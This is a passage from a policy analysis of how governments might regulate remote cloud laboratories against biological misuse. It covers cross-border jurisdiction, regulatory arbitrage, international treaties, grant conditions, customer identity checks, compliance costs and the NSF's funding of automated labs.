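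**A foreign customer uses a domestic lab.** The lab's government has most of the power in this case, but mainly over the provider. It can inspect the provider's records, halt a run, fine the provider and require it to check its customers. Officials may struggle to confirm that a foreign university employs the person who placed the order, and they can't arrest that person without help from the country where the person lives. That country may refuse, especially if the customer works for its government.

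**A domestic customer uses a foreign lab.** The customer's government can search their office and prosecute them. The US law on biological weapons, for example, covers offences that Americans commit abroad. But the government has to find out about the experiment first. Customs officers might notice a sample leaving the country, but not an order in which only data cross the border. The lab's government could stop the run, though the experiment may not break any of its laws. Investigators usually have to make a formal request for legal assistance to get the lab's records, which can take months. The records may still arrive in time for a prosecution, but not in time to stop an experiment that takes a day.

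**A provider moves or reroutes work.** A company with labs in two countries could accept an order in the stricter country and run it in the other, perhaps without telling the customer. The stricter government could still punish the company and any managers within its reach, but its inspectors couldn't enter the foreign lab. The other country's inspectors could, but they might have no rule to enforce. A law could address rerouting by making the company that accepts an order responsible for screening it, wherever the experiment runs. That law wouldn't help if the company left the stricter country entirely.

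A provider can also spread its technology without moving a lab. Strateos, for example, installs its software at clients' own sites. If a provider did this abroad, a foreign client could open its own lab to paying customers. The law would have to specify whether the software company or the lab's owner was responsible for screening those customers.

### One order in four countries

Suppose a company in Brazil asks an AI service in the United States to plan an experiment. The service's AI agent orders a biological material from a supplier in Germany, which ships it to a cloud lab in Singapore. The lab runs the experiment and sends the data to Brazil. All four are real companies with ordinary reasons to trade with one another.

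| Party | What it knows | What it may not know | What its government can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer in Brazil | The purpose, the plan and the results | Little, unless the agent acted without telling it | Search and prosecute the customer |
| AI service in the United States | The customer's requests, the agent's plan and the account details | Whether the lab ran the plan unchanged, and what was in the sample | Demand the service's records and restrict its business |
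| Supplier in Germany | The material, the buyer's account and the delivery address | The experiment and its purpose | Stop the shipment or require a licence |
| Cloud lab in Singapore | The protocol, the sample's label, the machine logs and the data | What the customer told the AI service, and whether other labs have related orders | Inspect the lab and stop the run |

The customer may be the only one who knows the whole plan, and a malicious customer would hide it. Each of the other three parties knows only a part, which probably looks harmless. Their governments can usually compel only the business in their own territory, and none of those governments has an obvious reason to investigate.

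Suppose the AI service notices an alarming request and closes the customer's account. It might report the customer to the US authorities, but the lab in Singapore could still run an order it had already received. American officials would have to identify the lab and persuade officials in Singapore to act. If the customer had used a downloadable AI model on its own computer, there would be no AI service to notice or report the request.

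Real orders could involve more than four parties. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect research tasks to pass between people and AI agents in chains that may cross institutional boundaries, and they want systems that track accountability along each chain. A modest first step would be a shared reference number that stayed with an order from the AI service to the supplier and the lab. Investigators could then match the companies' records without the companies having to see each other's confidential data. A customer could evade this by placing the orders separately, but a lab could treat a missing number as a reason to ask questions.

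### Would labs and customers move to avoid rules?

Nobody appears to have documented a cloud lab provider relocating to avoid stricter rules, known as regulatory arbitrage, or a customer choosing a foreign lab because it asked fewer questions. The lack of documented cases is only slightly reassuring, because there have been few rules on cloud labs to avoid.

Brockmann and colleagues report that the first cloud labs appeared in the United States and the United Kingdom, followed by China, Canada and Singapore. Researchers in other countries, including the Netherlands, are also working on automated laboratories. A standard adopted by the governments of the first five countries would cover everywhere that Brockmann and colleagues list as having cloud labs. However, China and Singapore don't belong to the Australia Group, so that group couldn't produce such a standard alone.

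Moving to another country would be expensive for a provider, which would have to ship or replace its instruments, test them again and hire people who can repair them. Its customers might need new permits to send samples abroad, and living samples can spoil on a long journey. A drug company may not want its secret molecules in a country with weak courts. Government contracts are another reason to stay. DARPA, the US military's research agency, chose Ginkgo Bioworks and Transcriptic for a $9.5 million award in 2018, according to an announcement that Brockmann and colleagues cite.

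Switching providers is also hard for customers, because Emerald has its own programming language for experiments and Ginkgo has its own software. Tessa Alexanian, quoted in the forum post *No, there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology*, says getting started is more like establishing "a client relationship" than opening an account and placing an order. AI agents may make switching easier if they become good at rewriting one lab's protocol for another.

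Moving work abroad would be easiest for providers that already have labs there and for customers who want only data. Governments competing for biotechnology might also welcome a new lab and impose few requirements on it. Only one of the 27 countries with laboratories at the highest biosafety level had comprehensive legislation on dual-use research, according to King's College London's *Global BioLabs Report 2023*. A country with a strict law on cloud labs would therefore be an exception, and a provider that disliked the law could choose among many other countries with advanced science.

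The clearest evidence of arbitrage in a remote service comes from computing. As the United States tightened controls on exports of AI chips to China, companies based there could no longer buy the most advanced chips but could apparently rent them in data centres elsewhere. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how demand then rose in neighbouring countries, with Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly among the ten largest importers of advanced American chips. Some of those chips were probably smuggled into China, so the imports don't measure renting alone. Computing is also easier to move than laboratory work, because a program can run on the same kind of chip anywhere, while a protocol usually has to be adapted to a new lab.

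People who badly want a result can split biological work between countries. In 2016 John Zhang, a fertility doctor from New York, announced the birth of a baby with DNA from three people, after a procedure that US regulators had not allowed. His team created the embryo in New York and transferred it to the mother in Mexico, where he said there were no rules. This single case can't show how common such behaviour is.

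Many synthetic DNA suppliers have no explicit duty to screen, so a malicious buyer could seek them out. Most of the evidence concerns this opportunity and doesn't show that buyers have used it.

A rule that costs established cloud labs a few salaries therefore seems unlikely to make them move abroad, but a company might build its next lab elsewhere if a licence took a year to obtain. Customers are a more immediate concern because they can switch labs without moving any equipment, and a malicious customer needs to find only one careless lab.

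Critics can also object that strict rules would push work onto privately owned machines, where no provider checks anything. The forum post mentions liquid-handling robots that cost about $16,000 each and come with free control software. A customer could buy about 15 of them for the reported minimum price of a year's contract with Emerald. An AI coding tool can help operate such a robot, but the owner still needs to understand the biology, and the robots work with only a limited range of other instruments. The post warns that buyers may regret getting a robot instead of learning to use a pipette.

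The objection is strongest for simple, repetitive experiments, which also need the least screening. Someone who needs many kinds of instruments would find a cloud lab much harder to replace. But robots will probably become cheaper and easier to use, so rules on cloud labs may offer less protection over time. Checks on the sale of DNA and other dangerous materials would still apply to anyone who owned the equipment.

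### The Biological Weapons Convention and Resolution 1540

Two international agreements already oblige governments to prevent the misuse of biology. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids its members from developing, producing, acquiring or keeping biological agents and toxins of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification. Under Article IV, each member must take "any necessary measures" to prohibit and prevent these activities in its territory or anywhere under its control. Members also may not help anyone else obtain biological weapons.

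A government that knowingly let a cloud lab develop a biological weapon for a foreign customer would break the convention. But each government decides which measures are necessary, so one may require labs to screen every protocol while another relies on its criminal law. The convention has no inspectors to compare the results, and negotiations on a verification system collapsed in 2001. Article X commits members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes. A country might complain that restrictions keeping its scientists from using foreign cloud labs violated that commitment.

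The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 in 2004, mainly to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups. It binds all UN members, including those outside the convention. Members must outlaw attempts by such groups to make or acquire these weapons, as well as helping or financing such attempts. They must also secure related materials and control their export.

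The resolution calls for "appropriate" and "effective" controls without defining either word. It defines "related materials" as materials, equipment and technology covered by treaties, international arrangements or national control lists. Its export provisions mention services such as finance and transport, but not running an experiment for a customer abroad. A Security Council committee reviews what countries report about their laws and helps arrange assistance, but it doesn't inspect laboratories.

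Neither agreement sets a standard for remote labs, because both specify what governments must prevent but let them choose how. They don't specify which customers a provider should verify, how long it should keep records or when it should refuse an order. A government that wants to regulate can still use them to present a screening law as a way of meeting obligations it already has.

Brockmann and colleagues briefed the EU and the Australia Group on cloud labs in March and May 2025. Their paper from the same year, which the EU helped to fund, grew out of those briefings. They recommend that the Australia Group discuss security standards for cloud labs and look for links with work under the Biological Weapons Convention. They also suggest using two existing series of meetings connected to Resolution 1540, the Wiesbaden Process for industry and the Erlangen Initiative for researchers. No government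 has to follow these recommendations, which come from independent researchers.

Experts from China, the United States and other countries make broader proposals in the INHR/CNAS dialogue's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks*. They want the convention's members to consider a way of getting scientific advice on AI and other new technologies. They also ask for safety tests that cover AI models, robotics and other tools together, though they don't name cloud labs. Organizations in China and the United States endorsed the recommendations, which suggests that experts in rival countries can agree on some of this. Governments have yet to take on the obligations.

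### Using markets, money and equipment as leverage

A country with a large market can make screening a condition of selling there. S. 3741 would do this for DNA by covering foreign suppliers that have American customers. A similar law for cloud labs could require any lab that sells experiments to people in the United States to screen all its customers. If the lab had to screen only its American customers, a customer in another country could still use it unchecked.

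This approach suits cases where domestic customers use foreign labs. A lab in Singapore that depended on American drug companies would probably comply, but a lab with no American customers could ignore the law, and a malicious customer outside the United States could use it. The US government would also have trouble collecting a fine from a foreign lab with no American assets, but it could penalize American customers who bought from labs without a certificate.

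Funding rules are easier to introduce, because a government can decide how researchers spend its money without regulating a foreign company directly. In May 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research in countries of concern, such as China, and in other countries without adequate oversight. An agency could likewise require grant holders to use only cloud labs that meet a screening standard, whatever country the labs are in. The requirement would not apply to privately funded customers, so it would cover fewer orders than a condition on market access.

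A government can also attach conditions to exported equipment. The US chip rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 applies to anyone who has the chips, including a foreign data centre that played no part in importing them (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). Exporters have to find out how a data centre checks its customers. If the data centre won't provide enough information, officials will presume that the exporter knew about a violation.

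The rule is also meant to stop operators from evading it by moving or dividing the work. Connected data centres count as one, so an operator can't stay below the threshold by splitting the computing among several sites. Commerce officials are considering further penalties, including import restrictions, for countries and companies that evade the rule, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

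A rule on cloud labs could likewise treat a provider's foreign and domestic sites as one lab. But the United States would have less leverage over lab equipment than it has over advanced chips, which few companies can make. If it attached strict conditions to ordinary lab robots, buyers could look for them elsewhere. Such conditions would work better on specialized instruments with few manufacturers. This approach also carries legal risk, since WilmerHale questions whether the Commerce Department has the authority to impose every part of the chip rule without a new law.

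### Recognizing audits and sharing alerts

A lab with customers in five countries might face five sets of inspections. Under mutual recognition, each government would accept an audit that another had approved. Chemical safety testing already works this way under a system that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) began in 1981. Participating governments accept one another's test data if the laboratory followed agreed methods and quality rules. Each country inspects its own laboratories, and teams from other countries evaluate its inspection program.

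Cloud labs could support such a system because it would reduce their costs and help them win foreign customers. It would also discourage labs from moving to countries outside the system, where they would have to meet each market's requirements separately. But the OECD system checks the reliability of a laboratory's data and does not cover customer screening, so governments would have to agree on a screening standard before they could recognize one another's audits.

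If one country certified careless labs, the others would have to accept those labs or suspend recognition, which could start a diplomatic dispute. Test orders would help here too. Auditors from one country could, with another government's permission, place harmless but suspicious-looking orders with labs in that government's country and compare how the labs responded.

Even if every lab is well audited, a customer refused by one can try another unless the labs can warn each other. Australia Group members already notify one another when they refuse an export licence, and the others are expected to consult the refusing member before approving essentially the same sale. Cloud labs could possibly share warnings through the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which, according to Brockmann and colleagues, includes a major cloud lab provider and several biofoundries. Those companies are used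 to screening DNA orders, but not to exchanging warnings about whole experiments.

Alerts that cross borders raise problems that domestic ones don't. European data protection law restricts the transfer of personal information to other countries, and a customer whom a lab refused by mistake might have to clear their name in several legal systems. Governments may also distrust each other's warnings, because an official could add a dissident scientist to the list or leave off a customer who worked for a secret state program.

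The recommendations from the INHR/CNAS dialogue also include a technical contact point in each country and regular sharing of information about threats. A lab could report to its own government, which would check the report before passing it on. This would reduce false alerts but add delay, and it would depend on each government's good faith. *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Attal-Juncqua, Mahoney and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants in a 2025 workshop in Paris also wanted AI and biosecurity experts to share information in ways that protect privacy. As with warnings between domestic labs, an alert could leave out the protocol, and officials could decide whether to release it.

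### Identity checks on foreign customers

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud computing providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when one used their service to train a large AI model. The proposal would also have let the department exempt some providers or restrict customers from particular countries, according to Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024). The Bureau of Industry and Security, the department's export control office, pointed out that other industries already had similar requirements.

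Industry and privacy groups objected. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024) argued that the proposal did not define the covered services coherently or explain what an adequate check would involve. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, noted in *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy* that providers would also need information from Americans, to confirm they weren't foreign. Providers would also have to keep foreign customers' addresses, payment details and records of each login for long periods, which might conflict with European privacy law.

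The department had not issued a final rule when President Biden left office in January 2025, and it is unclear whether it still plans to. The reporting duty for AI training relied on Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked on his first day back in office. The identity checks relied on a separate order that Trump signed at the end of his first term.

Similar checks would be easier for cloud labs. A computing company may have millions of accounts, many of them opened automatically, whereas a cloud lab has few customers and its staff usually talk to them before the first experiment. The lab could call a university's switchboard, ask for the head of the department and confirm that the project exists. The rule should also cover resellers, as the 2024 proposal did. Otherwise, a foreign company could buy lab time and pass it on to people the lab had never checked.

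It would make sense for labs to check every customer, not only foreign ones. Domestic customers can be dangerous too, and labs wouldn't have to decide who counts as foreign. But even a thorough check could miss a weapons program inside a real university, because the university would confirm everything the customer had said.

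## Should regulation come while the industry is small?

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what should change. By the time the harm is clear, companies have invested heavily, customers depend on the product, and change is slow and expensive. Cloud labs are still at the early stage. Only a handful sell varied experiments to outsiders, and no cases of misuse are publicly known. A government could therefore impose rules fairly cheaply, but it would have to guess which ones it needs.

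The early stage may not last long in the United States. In July 2026 the federal government announced funding for a network of 20 automated labs that outside researchers will be able to use remotely.

### The case for acting now

Consultation is easiest when there are few firms. Officials could visit every large US provider within a few weeks, watch how staff handle an order, and ask which checks would slow them down.

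Providers can also add safeguards more cheaply while they are still writing their software. A new ordering system can include separate credentials for AI agents and a step where a reviewer releases the run. If a provider adds these later, its customers may have to rewrite their own programs too. Delay can also leave older equipment without safeguards. For example, the White House policy of November 2026 requires built-in screening only in new benchtop DNA synthesizers, so existing machines are exempt from that requirement.

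A late rule would also face more opponents. If 50 labs were already operating without customer checks, many would ask for exemptions or long transition periods, and some would have the money to lobby for them. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues report that the start-up Lila Sciences has raised roughly half a billion dollars for robotic laboratories, and that another, Periodic Labs, raised $300 million in its first funding round. Both want to make their own discoveries, but either could later sell spare capacity to outsiders.

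Writing rules also takes time. S. 3741, the bill on DNA suppliers, would give the Commerce Department a year after enactment to write its rules. At METR's estimated doubling time of 4.3 months, the length of the tasks AI agents can complete on a computer would grow about sevenfold during that year (2^(12/4.3) ≈ 6.9). Agents could therefore become far better at planning experiments after a law passed but before its rules took effect.

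### The case for waiting

The lack of known misuse is the most obvious reason to delay regulation, but it is a weaker reason than it seems because no general law requires cloud labs to look for misuse or report it. If reviewers checked 10,000 orders, would have recognized any malicious one, and found none, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 orders were malicious. If they would have recognized only 20% of malicious orders, that upper limit would rise to about 15 in 10,000. Waiting therefore provides useful evidence only if someone is checking orders in the meantime.

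A better reason for caution is that legislators would have to define a cloud lab while the companies are still deciding what to sell. If Congress had passed a law in 2019, when signing up was easy and experiments were cheap, the law would probably have focused on strangers buying single experiments online. By 2026 Emerald was reportedly selling large annual contracts, Strateos was moving from hosting experiments to installing its software at customers' sites, and Ginkgo was competing with contract research organizations.

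A 2019 law that regulated only companies hosting experiments would therefore have been losing one of its main targets. Duties to check customers and keep records would have survived these changes better, because whoever runs the machines can carry them out whether an experiment costs $25 or $25,000. Limits on the number of plates, or rules about a particular kind of ordering software, would probably have needed rewriting. This is an argument for choosing early rules carefully rather than having none.

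### What compliance costs a small firm

Fixed compliance costs are harder on small firms. Suppose a safety officer, a screening system, staff training and an annual audit cost $500,000 a year. That is 10% of revenue for a firm with $5 million in revenue, but 0.5% for one with $100 million. The small firm might lose its entire profit, while the large one could raise its prices slightly. The example exaggerates the difference somewhat, because a large lab has more orders and would spend more on screening, but even a small lab needs at least one qualified reviewer.

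Small firms should not be exempted to save them money, because a lab with ten employees can grow a dangerous virus, and a malicious customer would look for the exempt labs. Duties should depend on the work a lab does. The table is based on the assumptions that customer checks and record keeping alone cost $75,000 a year, and that a public service could halve the cost of the full set of duties by reviewing difficult orders and running tests for every lab.

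| Arrangement | Cost per firm | Share of $5 million revenue | Share of $100 million revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every lab carries out all the duties itself | $500,000 | 10% | 0.5% |
| A lab with only low-risk work checks customers and keeps records | $75,000 | 1.5% | 0.075% |
| A lab with riskier work uses the public service | $250,000 | 5% | 0.25% |

The tiered duties help most labs, but a small lab that works with pathogens still pays a lot to comply. That may be acceptable, since such a lab needs a qualified reviewer whatever its size. The government could reduce the cost by paying for tools that no small lab could develop alone. For example, S. 3741, a U.S. Senate bill, would require NIST to test screening methods and build prototype models that predict what a DNA sequence does. A similar program for cloud labs could maintain a secret set of test protocols and employ a few specialists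 in toxic chemistry or virology to advise on doubtful orders.

If the government offered a free screening service, taxpayers would cover part of the industry's safety costs. This seems reasonable while there are few labs and the public benefits from careful screening, though the government could charge providers more as they grow. The service would need enough staff to answer quickly, or labs would stop using it.

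### Rules that are easy to change

Collingridge thought that people could seldom predict a technology's effects well enough to control it in advance, so he recommended decisions that are easy to correct if they prove wrong. For cloud labs, the simplest such decision is to require registration. Each lab could report on a short annual form how many outside customers it has, how many orders it refused on safety grounds and how many runs an AI agent submitted without human approval. If the answers showed little to worry about, the government could drop the form without having closed a business or delayed many experiments.

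Legislators could also write stricter duties in advance and have them take effect when tests show that a danger has grown. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues at Harvard want a threshold of biological capability for autonomous labs but don't suggest a figure. One possible test would give novices an AI agent and a cloud lab account and ask them to complete a difficult but harmless experiment. The law might require full protocol screening once 30% of them succeeded.

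The result would be uncertain unless the test were large. If 6 of 20 novices succeeded, the observed rate would be 30%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 12% to 54%. With 60 successes among 200 novices, it would narrow to between 24% and 37%. A test that large could be very expensive at current cloud lab prices, so the law would have to specify in advance what happens when the result is unclear. It could apply the duties whenever 30% lies within the interval, which would sometimes impose them too soon but seldom too late.

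The choice of experiment would matter too, because AI developers might train agents on a published test, and an agent that could make a fluorescent protein might still fail with a virus. Legislators would also have to decide whether a success counts when lab staff helped. It should count if they want to measure what a stranger could achieve through a real provider.

A sunset clause ends a rule on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. This protects firms from rules that are no longer needed and makes officials show what a rule has achieved. But a rule can also expire because the legislature is deadlocked. A US program that required high-risk chemical facilities to guard against terrorism lapsed in July 2023 after the Senate failed to renew it, although the House had voted overwhelmingly for an extension. A cloud lab law could lapse in the same way while its inspectors were still learning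 their work.

Firms might also delay spending money to comply with a rule that was about to expire. A mixed design could avoid some of these problems. Duties to check customers and keep records would continue until the legislature repealed them. Technical details, such as lists of experiments that need expert review, would expire after three years unless the regulator updated them.

### The governance sandbox in S. 3741

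In financial regulation, a sandbox usually lets companies try a new product on real customers under relaxed rules and a regulator's supervision. Section 5 of S. 3741 uses the word differently. It would require the head of NIST to set up a "biotechnology governance sandbox environment" within a year of enactment, working with other agencies, companies, universities and civil society. NIST would have four jobs:

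- provide secure testing of tools for biosecurity, biosafety and responsible innovation
- involve outside experts in developing and testing suitable levels and methods of governance
- carry out measurement research to support technical standards
- report each year to the Secretary of Commerce on any promising approaches

The section gives NIST no power to waive rules, so a DNA supplier or a lab registered for select agents that took part would still have to meet all its legal duties. The section does not mention cloud labs, and the bill sets aside no specific sum for the work.

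NIST could probably still include cloud labs. The section lets it contract with private companies for access to the places it needs for testing tools, so it could rent time at a commercial lab. It might send the same 200 harmless orders, 20 of them written to look suspicious, through two screening procedures. One might check only the customer and the materials, while the other also had an expert read each protocol. NIST could compare how many suspicious orders each procedure caught, how many ordinary orders it delayed and how many hours it took. A legislature could learn more from this than from more predictions by supporters and opponents, and no provider would need an exemption to take part.

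The bill's timetable makes the sandbox less useful. A separate section gives the director of the White House science office 90 days from enactment to assess federal biosecurity oversight and write a plan to improve it. The director must consider the sandbox's findings when carrying out the plan, but NIST has a year to set the sandbox up. The director could therefore finish the plan and start carrying it out nine months before the first test. Congress could fix this by requiring the director to revise the plan after each annual report.

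### Public money for automated labs

While Congress considers these bills, federal agencies are paying for new labs. In July 2025, the National Science Foundation (NSF) invited applications for a network of "programmable cloud laboratories", to which users would send their own experiments as software. In its call for proposals, *Test Bed* (2025), NSF planned to spend $100 million on four to six sites. A year later, it announced $380 million over four years for 20 teams, with at least $20 million more from the Astera Institute, a science charity. The sites cover fields from biology and chemistry to metals and electronics.

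One of the $20 million awards went to Boston University (2026), whose existing cloud lab will host work on subjects including vaccines and genetic engineering. The team wants ordering an experiment to be as simple as asking an AI tool a question. A researcher might ask what happens if a particular gene goes into a bacterium, and the system would design a test, check that it met safety guidelines and offer a button to start it. Penn State received the same amount for a node with 21 industry and institutional partners. In autumn 2026, NSF also announced plans to invest up to $75 million over five years in new instruments for the network, according to *NSF Launches Major STEM Initiatives*.

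The network is part of the Genesis Mission, a national program on AI for science that President Trump created in November 2025. The Department of Energy started it with its own research. In March 2026 the department invited proposals in 21 areas and expected to spend about $294 million on them, according to Inside Government Contracts' *DOE Announces a New Funding Opportunity Under the Genesis Mission* (2026). It announced 278 projects in July. In October it announced 12 larger awards worth $159 million, described in its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

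The total for all agencies is much larger, at more than $5 billion, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). But much of the money has little to do with cloud labs. The October awards, for instance, include projects on fusion energy, particle accelerators and quantum computing. The most relevant Energy Department project may be OPAL, a network of automated biology labs at four national laboratories. PNNL, the national laboratory in Washington State that helps lead OPAL, has a new automated platform for studying microbes that grow without oxygen. FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026) reports that the Genesis Mission's list of national challenges now also includes autonomous experimentation in biology.

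### What the security terms require

NSF's call for proposals contains more security terms than any US law written for cloud labs. Each node must guard against inappropriate use, control access and monitor what users do. Applicants had to explain how they would vet users and experiments. The software must produce detailed reports that an auditor could check. NSF also expects first-time users to have laboratory experience, which would exclude the complete novices who worry many biosecurity researchers.

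These terms set out what a node must achieve but mostly let it choose how. They include no minimum identity check, no record-keeping period and no procedure for warning other nodes about a refused customer. NSF encourages experiments in which AI chooses the next step, but its call does not specify when a person must approve one. An NSF official promised in the July announcement that researchers and students would work "alongside the automated systems at every step", but the announcement doesn't bind the nodes.

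One of the terms was out of date almost from the start. It required nodes to follow federal policies on dual-use research and enhanced pathogens, but two months earlier President Trump had ordered agencies to revise or replace those policies. The new policy came out in the same week as the awards. Under it, a biotechnology node would probably have to assess private customers' experiments too, while a node that only tests metals would have little to assess.

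The order that created the Genesis Mission, the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), calls for the "highest standards of vetting and authorization" for users, along with cybersecurity and compliance with export controls. It also gave the Energy Department 240 days, until 22 July 2026, to review federal robotic labs and the technical and operational standards they need. The order does not mention biosecurity, so someone could meet its requirements by protecting data and computers from foreign spies without checking whether an experiment is dangerous.

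### Could grant conditions set a standard first?

NSF is in a good position to set a standard before Congress does. Its 20 nodes will outnumber the commercial cloud labs that accept varied work from outsiders. The nodes already have to agree on common formats for data, protocols and AI tools, so they could agree on customer checks in the same meetings. NSF also releases funding one year at a time, based partly on whether nodes meet agreed measures of progress, which could include the share of suspicious test orders a node catches. Some changes might need the universities' consent, since NSF has already made the awards.

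Nodes must be ready to serve outside users within two years of starting, which probably means 2028, so NSF could write a security standard in the first year and test it with harmless orders in the second. Software companies that built the security features for 20 publicly funded nodes could then sell the same features to commercial labs at little extra cost.

Reviewers in a linked network could also catch problems that separate companies would miss. Douglas Densmore, who founded Boston University's cloud lab, wants studies to be able to move from node to node as they need different equipment. If each study kept one record throughout, a reviewer could see the whole experiment even when each node ran only a part. The conditions would have to make one node responsible for that review, or each might assume that another had done it.

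Voluntary targets alone seem unlikely to produce such a standard in time. The Oak Ridge roadmap by Ferreira da Silva and colleagues sets a one-year goal for screening "at the digital-physical interface" and a two-year goal for identifying AI agents across institutions. But when they reviewed the 14 goals from their previous roadmap after a year, they provisionally rated none as fully achieved, six as partly met, seven as open and one as needing a new definition.

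Grant conditions also have limits, since they don't bind a private lab that takes no federal money. Companies lead only 19 of the Energy Department's 278 July projects, according to GovCon Wire, though AIP counts 157 companies among the participants. The department could reach those companies by applying the conditions to partners as well as project leaders. The conditions should also cover the whole facility, or a lab could still run its private projects carelessly.

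NSF also has mixed incentives. It wants the nodes to attract many users quickly, and Densmore describes his aim as lowering "the barrier to engagement", but a strict identity check works against both goals. NIST could write the standard and test the nodes, leaving NSF to decide what happens to a failing node's funding. This division of work would not require a new agency.

DNA screening has progressed slowly and still depends on funding conditions rather than a general law, which suggests that Congress might not follow a grant standard with legislation. A working standard might even reduce the pressure for a law, because officials could cite it as proof that they had dealt with the problem. But it would also give legislators tested wording and real figures for costs and false alarms, which they lack now.

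The NSF awards last four years, and the nodes must plan to keep operating afterwards. From about 2030, when the security conditions attached to the grants run out, some nodes may depend on paying customers. Before then, NSF could ask each node to write the same customer checks into its contracts with users and partners. A node could still drop the checks later, so only a law could make them permanent.
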